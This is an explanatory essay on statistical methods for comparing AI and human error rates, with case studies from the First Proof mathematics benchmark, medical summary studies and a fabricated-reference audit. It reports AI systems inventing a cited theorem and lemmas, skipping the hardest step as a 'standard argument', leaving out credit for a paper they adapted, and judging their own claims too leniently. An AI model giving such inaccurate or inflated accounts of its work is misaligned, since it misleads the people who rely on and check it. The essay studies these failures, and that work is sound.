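People and AI systems should have the same opportunity to revise or withhold their work. AI systems often generate several solutions and submit only the best. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the strongest answer, and says human contestants would probably score higher too if they could do the same. Suppose a person and an AI system each have a 50% chance of solving a problem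 in one attempt. If the system makes four independent attempts and can always identify a correct one when it exists, it will fail on only about 6% of problems.

People can also get this advantage. In First Proof's second round, an expert refereed each human solution before the test and some contributors revised theirs, but the AI systems had to solve the problems without further interaction. Using those human solutions as a control would make the AI systems look worse. After the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, Tao wrote that the measured capability of AI tools can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help they get and how people report the results.

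### Adjusting for difficulty

Sometimes the AI system and the people being compared have already done different work. For example, the AI may have made mostly easy claims while the people made mostly hard ones. The team then has to adjust the comparison for that difference.

| | AI claims | AI errors | Human claims | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Hard | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
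| All | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 1,000 | 91 (9.1%) |

The AI system has twice the human error rate on both easy and hard claims, yet its overall error rate is less than half the human rate because 90% of the AI claims are easy and 90% of the human claims are hard. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

*Standardization* removes the effect by applying one mix of difficulty to both sides:

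Standardized rate = share easy × error rate on easy claims + share hard × error rate on hard claims

If half the claims are easy and half are hard, the AI rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, and the human rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

| Mix applied to both sides | AI rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, as in the AI work | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| Half easy, half hard | 11% | 5.5% |
| 10% easy, as in the human work | 18.2% | 9.1% |

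The AI error rate is twice the human rate for both easy and hard claims, so it is twice the human rate under any mix of the two. In other cases, the mix can determine which overall rate is lower. If the AI system's error rate on hard claims were 5% instead of 20%, its overall rate would be higher than the human rate when fewer than a sixth of the claims were hard and lower when more were. The team should then report both categories separately and use the mix of the work that the AI system would actually do.

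Standardization can't make up for a lack of data. The human rate on easy claims comes from one error in 100 claims, with a Wilson interval of about 0.2% to 5.4%. That uncertainty alone puts the human rate for a mix of 90% easy claims anywhere from about 1.2% to 5.9%, so people might do worse than the AI system's 3.8%. The conclusion about hard claims is much safer, because the intervals, 13% to 29% for the AI system and 8% to 12% for people, don't overlap. A team that can still choose its sample should check equal numbers of easy and hard claims from both the AI system and people.

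Someone also has to grade the difficulty of the tasks, preferably before anyone attempts them. Graders who know the results may assume that any task the AI system solved was easy. The "hard" category will then contain mostly the system's failures, which inflates its error rate on hard tasks.

A correctly graded test can still be uninformative. AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. The score therefore mostly reflected that year's mix of problems.

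### Paired comparisons and McNemar's test

A *paired design* avoids the adjustment by having humans and AI attempt the same tasks. Researchers can sometimes find pairs in existing data. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), for example, compares human and AI peer reviews using only papers that had one of each, so differences between the papers can't explain differences between the reviews.

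Suppose an AI system and a group of mathematicians each prove the same 200 lemmas, and the checkers reach these verdicts.

| | Human proof right | Human proof wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI proof right | 176 | 4 |
| AI proof wrong | 14 | 6 |

The AI system got 20 lemmas wrong (10%) and the mathematicians got 10 wrong (5%). The 182 lemmas on which both were right or both were wrong don't help to tell them apart. *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, therefore uses only the other 18. If b is the number of tasks on which only the AI system was wrong and c is the number on which only the person was wrong, the test statistic is

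(b − c)² / (b + c)

For these figures the test statistic is (14 − 4)²/18, or about 5.6, which is above the 3.84 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level. With only 18 disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. If each side were equally likely to be wrong in a disagreement, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time, so the difference is still significant.

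A test that ignored the pairing would give a statistic of about 3.6, just short of significance. Pairing helps because the AI system and people tend to fail on the same lemmas. If their errors were unrelated, they would share only about one failure, leaving 19 lemmas that only the AI system got wrong and nine that only people got wrong. McNemar's statistic would then also be about 3.6, so pairing would not help.

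### How many claims a comparison needs

A study that is too small will often miss a real difference. With separate groups, the number of claims needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.842 gives the study 80% power. For error rates of 5% and 10%, n is about 435.

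| True error rates | Claims needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,320 |
| 5% and 6% | About 8,160 |

Detecting a doubling of the error rate takes far more claims when errors are rare. A study with 50 claims in each group would have roughly a 15% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 5% and 10%. A result of "no significant difference" from such a study is weak evidence that AI systems and people are equally reliable.

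A comparison needs a larger sample when checkers miss errors. If they find only half the errors on both sides, true rates of 5% and 10% are measured as 2.5% and 5%, and each group needs about 905 claims. Clustering multiplies that number by the design effect. Pairing can reduce the sample needed. If the two sides' failures overlap as much as they did on the 200 lemmas, about 280 lemmas are enough to distinguish 5% from 10%, compared with about 435 if their errors are unrelated.

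### Choosing the human control

The right control group depends on the decision that the comparison is meant to inform.

| Control | What the comparison answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Experts working without AI | Does the system make fewer errors than skilled people do on their own? | Making sure that nobody uses AI |
| Experts working with AI | Would the error rate rise if the AI system worked alone? | The result dates quickly as the tools change |
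| Past literature | Is the new AI work as reliable as what readers already rely on? | Different tasks and stages; the system may have seen the papers in training |
| An earlier AI model | Is the system improving? | Says nothing about how it compares with people |

Suppose unaided experts make errors in 10% of their proofs, the AI system in 8%, and experts who use the system in 4%. The company that makes the system could truthfully say it is more reliable than experts. But a university whose mathematicians already use the system would double its error rate by letting the system work alone.

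Past literature is the easiest control to obtain because the work already exists, but it violates several conditions for a fair comparison. Checkers may recognize famous papers, and journals have already filtered out some errors. It is most useful to readers deciding whether to trust AI-written papers as much as published journal papers, since they care about the finished product.

Comparing two models is much easier, because a team can give both the same problems, budget and tools, as FrontierMath Erdős does. But the problems and scoring have to stay the same. Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling First Proof's second and third rounds into one success rate, because the problems and scoring changed between rounds.

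"Expert" can mean anything from a graduate student to a leading specialist, and a weak control group makes the AI system look good. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people were in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. It also asks for the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI test. A developer without a human baseline should explain why a comparison would not be appropriate or feasible. These requirements would also suit mathematics.

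### Volume and undetected errors

One objection to these comparisons is that AI could do more harm than humans at the same error rate, because AI systems produce more work and their mistakes are harder to find. There is some evidence for both claims. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the AI models in First Proof's first round solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The article also describes AI proofs that overstate a published result they cite, or that contain a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

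But some AI errors, such as references to papers that don't exist, are easy to find. Researchers therefore need to measure the detection rate, the share of errors that somebody finds, separately for each kind of error.

The count that matters for the objection is

Undetected errors = volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

| | Claims per year | Error rate | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
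|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| AI, with the same rates | 10,000 | 5% | 60% | 200 |
| AI, with errors harder to find | 10,000 | 5% | 30% | 350 |
| AI, with errors harder to find but rarer | 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 70 |

In the last row, the AI system makes a fifth as many errors per claim as people do, but three and a half times as many errors go undetected in total. To match the human total of 20 with a detection rate of 30%, its error rate would have to be below 0.3%. The objection is right about the number of undetected errors, but that number leaves out the benefits. At an error rate of 5%, the AI system produces 9,500 correct claims a year, compared with 950 from people.

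Volume makes no difference to someone deciding whether to rely on one claim. If authors withdraw every detected error, about 2% of the remaining claims are wrong in both of the first two rows. The share rises to 3.6% in the third row because errors there are harder to detect.

The comparison can also be misleading if checkers catch AI errors and human errors at different rates. Suppose the true error rates are 10% for AI and 5% for people, and the same blinded checkers find 30% of the AI errors and 60% of the human ones. Both measured rates will be 3%. To correct for this, the team has to estimate the checkers' sensitivity separately for AI errors and human errors.

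The error rate is the better guide when an AI system would replace people on a fixed set of tasks, because the volume of work stays the same. The number of errors matters more when AI work is added to human work and other people build on the results, especially if checkers are already busy. Suppose experts can check 1,000 claims a year and find 60% of the errors in what they check. With 1,000 human claims a year at an error rate of 5%, they find 30 errors and miss 20. If AI systems add 10,000 claims with the same error rate and the experts check a random 1,000 of the 11,000, they still find about 30 errors but miss about 520. Without more checking, the error rate for all 11,000 claims would have to fall to about 0.2% for the experts to miss only 20.

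## What comparisons of AI and human work have found

No published comparison of AI and human research meets all of these conditions. The closest studies each lack something different, such as a human group, enough tasks or a record of who used AI.

### Wikipedia and Britannica

A good model for comparing AI and human work is *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a report by Jim Giles that the journal *Nature* published in December 2005. It compared science entries in Wikipedia, which volunteers write, and Encyclopaedia Britannica. *Nature* sent specialists pairs of entries on the same subject without telling them which encyclopaedia each came from, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. They found four serious errors in each encyclopaedia.

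The same person judged both entries on a subject, so a reviewer's strictness affected both encyclopaedias. If errors occur independently, two equally accurate encyclopaedias would differ by this much only about 2% of the time. But errors cluster in weak entries, and if clustering increased the variance of the difference by 40%, the result would no longer be significant. Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors, which is too few to compare them, because those counts are consistent with either having three times the other's rate of serious errors.

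In March 2006 Britannica published a rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed*, and asked *Nature* to retract the report. *Fatally Flawed* said that some of the material *Nature* sent to reviewers came from other Britannica publications, and that some reviewers saw only extracts, so they reported information as missing when it was in the full article. It also said that *Nature* hadn't verified the reviewers' criticisms, some of which were wrong, and that the result wasn't close, since *Nature* had counted a third more errors in Wikipedia.

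*Nature* refused to retract, saying that it had treated both encyclopaedias the same way and that reviewers who didn't know the source had no reason to make more mistakes about one than the other. This is a good defence of the finding that Wikipedia had more errors, but mistaken criticisms can still change how large the difference is. If 30 of the errors counted on each side were mistaken, the true counts would be 132 and 93, and Wikipedia would have 42% more errors instead of 32%. Blinding also can't correct for the use of extracts, because cutting an entry creates omissions whether or not the reviewer knows its source.

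### First Proof's first batch

In First Proof, blinded experts judged AI-written mathematics only in the second batch, after an informal first trial. For that trial, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research that they had already answered in unpublished proofs of about five pages or less. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) invited anyone to try the questions before the answers appeared on 13 February. They set no formal grading scheme and wrote that ten questions were too few for a benchmark.

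According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organizers found that public AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and believed at least six of the model's proofs were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six.

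OpenAI says that for some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts, and it presented that one. Without the discarded attempts, nobody can work out how often the model was wrong.

### Thirty-nine answers in the second batch

The organizers ran the second batch themselves, from 28 May to 1 June 2026. They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic *harnesses*, programs that call public AI models many times and check the output. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University; Moonshot, from the University of California, Los Angeles; and Momus, from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten unpublished problems without human help.

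Thirty specialists refereed the answers, with two or three assigned to each. They saw animal names such as Ocelot and Badger instead of the systems' names. An editorial board then gave each answer one of four grades, and the top two counted as passes. The table counts the verdicts in Abouzaid and colleagues' report on the batch.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passes | Cost |
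|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | About $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 of 39 | About $9,116 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. That is a fair measure of what the four systems could do together, but a user who picked one answer at random would have had a 56% chance of picking a failing one.

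Server errors at OpenAI stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6, which is why there are 39 answers instead of 40. The missing answer has led to conflicting scores. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system "six or seven" out of ten. In October the organizers said that ProofCouncil had reached nine, two more than in the second batch, which implies seven in June. They had earlier called it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved problem 6, so the seven may include that problem even though ProofCouncil never answered it. Momus's developers report that timeouts or a similar fault corrupted at least four of its calls to the underlying model, so some of its nine failures may not reflect its mathematical ability.

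The failure rate depends on whether unfinished answers count as wrong. At least five of the 22 failing answers included a statement that they were incomplete. Counting those five as blanks leaves 17 wrong answers out of 34, or 50%.

A much stricter definition of error would also count faulty references. The organizers told referees that a comprehensible, correct proof should get at least "minor revisions", even if its citations were bad. Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 11 of the 17 passing answers, so no more than six of the 39 answers, or 15%, had both sound mathematics and sound references. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had also written the problem. Two didn't cite the paper, and the third cited it only as background.

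Some of the mathematical failures were easy for a specialist to spot. On problem 4, ChatGPT deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement ChatGPT was supposed to prove. Its mistake on problem 5 was harder to see. It cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning that it may fail on a set of measure zero. The proof needed the result to hold at every point, and the organizers thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

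Referees often found proofs with the routine steps written out in great detail and the hardest step skipped as a "standard argument". A checker who samples steps at random from such a proof will mostly see correct ones.

The answers also tended to fail together. On problem 3, Moonshot and ChatGPT both relied on two key lemmas that the works they cited didn't contain, which isn't surprising because Moonshot uses ChatGPT's underlying model. Across all the problems, the correlation between verdicts on the same problem (ρ) is about 0.4. This gives a design effect of about 2.2, so the 39 answers are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. With that effective sample size, the 95% Wilson interval for the 56% failure rate runs from about 34% to 76%.

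### Why the second batch has no human control

Nature reported in its news pages that the AI models "didn’t live up to the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians". The second batch of problems can't show this, because no mathematician took the test. The organizers only accepted problems that their contributors had already solved, which guaranteed a human success rate of 100%.

The contributors also had far more time. Problem 5 took its three authors four to five weeks, and two mathematicians worked on problem 6 for four to five months in all, but problem 7 took its authors a few hours. Schwartz had spent about four years, on and off, on the older conjecture behind problem 2.

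The human and AI solutions were also reviewed differently. The contributors could revise their solutions after a report from one referee they had suggested, while the AI answers went to two or three referees and could not be revised. The referees of the AI answers all knew they were reading AI work, so hiding the systems' names prevented favouritism between systems but not a general bias for or against AI.

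The choice of problems may have disadvantaged the AI systems. Before the test, contributors tried their problems on several models, including Momus's base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. None solved any of the ten problems that made the final list. The effect may be small, since the organizers discarded only two candidates at this stage, both because the answer followed easily from published work.

Not all of the human solutions were complete. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who posed it proved the inequality for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect that proving it for the full range, up to one third, may be as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil passed with a different partial answer, which covers probabilities of the form 1/k, and 2/k when k is at least 6. Which partial answer is better is a matter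 of taste.

A proper control would give specialists who hadn't seen the problems the same 24 hours, and the referees would read their answers mixed in with the AI ones. The human failure rate might be high. The contributor of problem 10 expected a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in the field to need two or three weeks. But one referee thought an expert who knew the right papers could solve problem 1 in a few hours.

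### Negative scores in the third batch

The third batch, in October 2026, tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra; a new version of ProofCouncil; MerLean, an academic harness; Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5; and Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3. The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) says it introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one.

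*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the correctness scale, which runs from −1 to 1. An answer counts as correct if its referees' scores average at least 0.5. For illustration, the last column of the table uses a simpler scheme, with one point for a correct answer, minus one for any other answer and zero for a blank.

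| System | Correct | Submitted | Share of all ten problems | Share of submitted answers | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 10 | 70% | 70% | 4 |
| MerLean | 4 | 10 | 40% | 40% | −2 |
| Siege | 3 | 5 | 30% | 60% | 1 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% | −10 |

Siege declined five of the ten problems and solved three, so it was correct on 30% of the set and 60% of the answers it submitted. MerLean solved four but submitted six answers that fell short, and the illustrative scheme ranks it below Siege. A mathematician who has to check every answer herself might agree with that ranking, but one who can run Lean on the results might prefer MerLean.

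Astra and ProofCouncil answered every problem and got a higher share of their answers right than Siege, which declined some. Siege gave only five answers, though, so its 60% is uncertain, with a Wilson interval from 23% to 88%. The results also don't show whether Siege declined the right problems, because nobody graded the answers it would have given.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed five of ten problems in June, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven of a different ten in October, while the cost of the run fell from $117 to $36. The higher score may not mean that the newer system is better, because two equally good systems could easily score five and seven on different sets of ten problems. The limit on the length of the human proofs had also risen from eight pages to 12, and the grading had changed.

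Comparing systems within a batch avoids those changes. In June, on the nine problems that both answered, ProofCouncil passed two that ChatGPT failed, and the reverse never happened. In October, ProofCouncil solved three that Astra missed and missed one that Astra solved. The combined split is five to one, and if the harness made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. ProofCouncil may well be better than a single query to its main model, as the organizers believe, but 19 shared problems are too few to tell.

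Answers with correct mathematics often had poor citations. The referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. So although 70% of Astra's answers were correct, at most 40% were both correct and adequately cited.

Results on the same ten problems also depend heavily on the judge. Jiang and colleagues' own harness, Ansatz, recorded solutions to nine of them, as many as ProofCouncil, but a language model accepted those nine and no expert has graded them. In a separate test on the second batch, the AI workers reviewed their own claims and rejected three of 831 (0.4%). A fresh AI verifier then reread 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20 (10%). The 206 weren't a random sample, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but self-review was clearly too lenient.

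### Hospital summaries and data extraction

Some medical studies include a human comparison group. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., *JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) compared two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, one written by a physician and one by a language model. Physicians rated each summary and counted its errors without knowing its source.

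The reviewers rated overall quality about equally, at 3.67 out of 5 for the model's summaries and 3.77 for the physicians'. But the model's summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors, about 60% more than the physicians' 1.82. The typical error was about as dangerous in both groups, but the model's summaries had a higher total score for potential harm because they contained more errors. Both averages were below 1 on a harm scale that goes up to 7.

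This is close to the paired design that a fair comparison needs, since both summaries describe the same patient. However, reviewers may have guessed the source, because the model's summaries were more concise and less comprehensive. The physicians had also treated the patients and may have known things that were not in the notes. A reviewer who relied on the notes could mistake such a detail for an invention, which would make the physicians' error count too high.

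The study compares an unedited AI draft with a physician's finished text. A hospital would normally have a physician correct the draft before signing it, and the error rate after correction could be lower or higher than 1.82.

In a 2025 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Gartlehner and colleagues tested AI and people working together on data extraction for systematic reviews, the job of copying facts such as patient numbers and results out of published studies. Within six reviews already under way, one group of researchers checked data that a version of Claude had extracted, and another group extracted the data without AI. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, and the people who judged the errors didn't know which group had produced them.

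Researchers who used AI got 91.0% of the items right, compared with 89.0% for those who didn't. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without, and using AI saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The human error rate of 11% is also useful to know, since systematic reviews guide medical decisions and many readers would expect a rate closer to zero.

The two-point advantage is less certain than it would be with 9,341 independent items, because each study supplied about 148 of them. At a ρ of only 0.05, the design effect would be about 8, and the margin of error would be about 2.5 points either way if the two groups were treated as separate samples. The time saving seems better supported than the gain in accuracy. Neither result shows how accurate the AI system would be if nobody checked its work.

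### Judging AI and human papers together

Both medical studies used short texts that can be checked against a fairly clear source of truth. No 2026 study with a large enough human group seems to have made a similar blinded comparison of complete research papers.

Liu and colleagues' study of research plans comes closest, but it included only eight human plans, and plans contain no results that could be wrong. If 10% of human plans contained errors, a sample of eight would have no errors about 43% of the time.

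The amount of expert time required is one likely reason for the gap. First Proof needed 30 specialists and a two-day meeting to judge 39 short answers. Distinguishing even error rates as far apart as 20% and 40% would take 82 papers in each of two groups, or 328 reports at two referees per paper. Research papers are also usually much longer than the 12 pages First Proof allowed per answer.

### Fabricated references before and after 2023

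The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in May 2026, covers about 2.5 million papers and 97 million references, so chance has little effect on its results. But it compares the biomedical literature with that of the recent past and has no separate AI and human groups.

The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026. The reported increase of more than twelvefold may be in the number of fabricated references rather than affected papers, or may cover a different period.

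AI is the most plausible cause of the increase. Language models can produce convincing references to papers that don't exist, and the increase coincides with their spread among authors. If the 2023 rate had continued, about a tenth of the affected papers in early 2026 would still have had a fabricated reference. The other nine tenths are due to whatever changed after 2023. The 2023 figure may also include some AI errors, since ChatGPT was already available.

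Part of the increase could also come from more activity by companies that sell fake papers, or from a change in the mix of journals in the index. The first explanation overlaps with AI use, because these companies can now use language models to write the papers. The audit can't separate these causes because it has no data on which authors used AI or for what.

For the same reason, the audit gives no error rate for AI-written papers. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose by about 0.33 percentage points. If AI caused the whole rise and authors used it for references in half of all papers, about 0.7% of the papers where they used it would have a fabricated reference because of AI. If they used it in only one paper in 20, the figure would be about 6.5%. The audit is compatible with both figures, but they would lead an editor to very different views of a manuscript written with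 AI.

Researchers could narrow this range by comparing papers that declare AI use with papers from the same journals and months that don't. The comparison would have its own bias, because authors who don't notice an invented reference may also be less likely to mention using AI.
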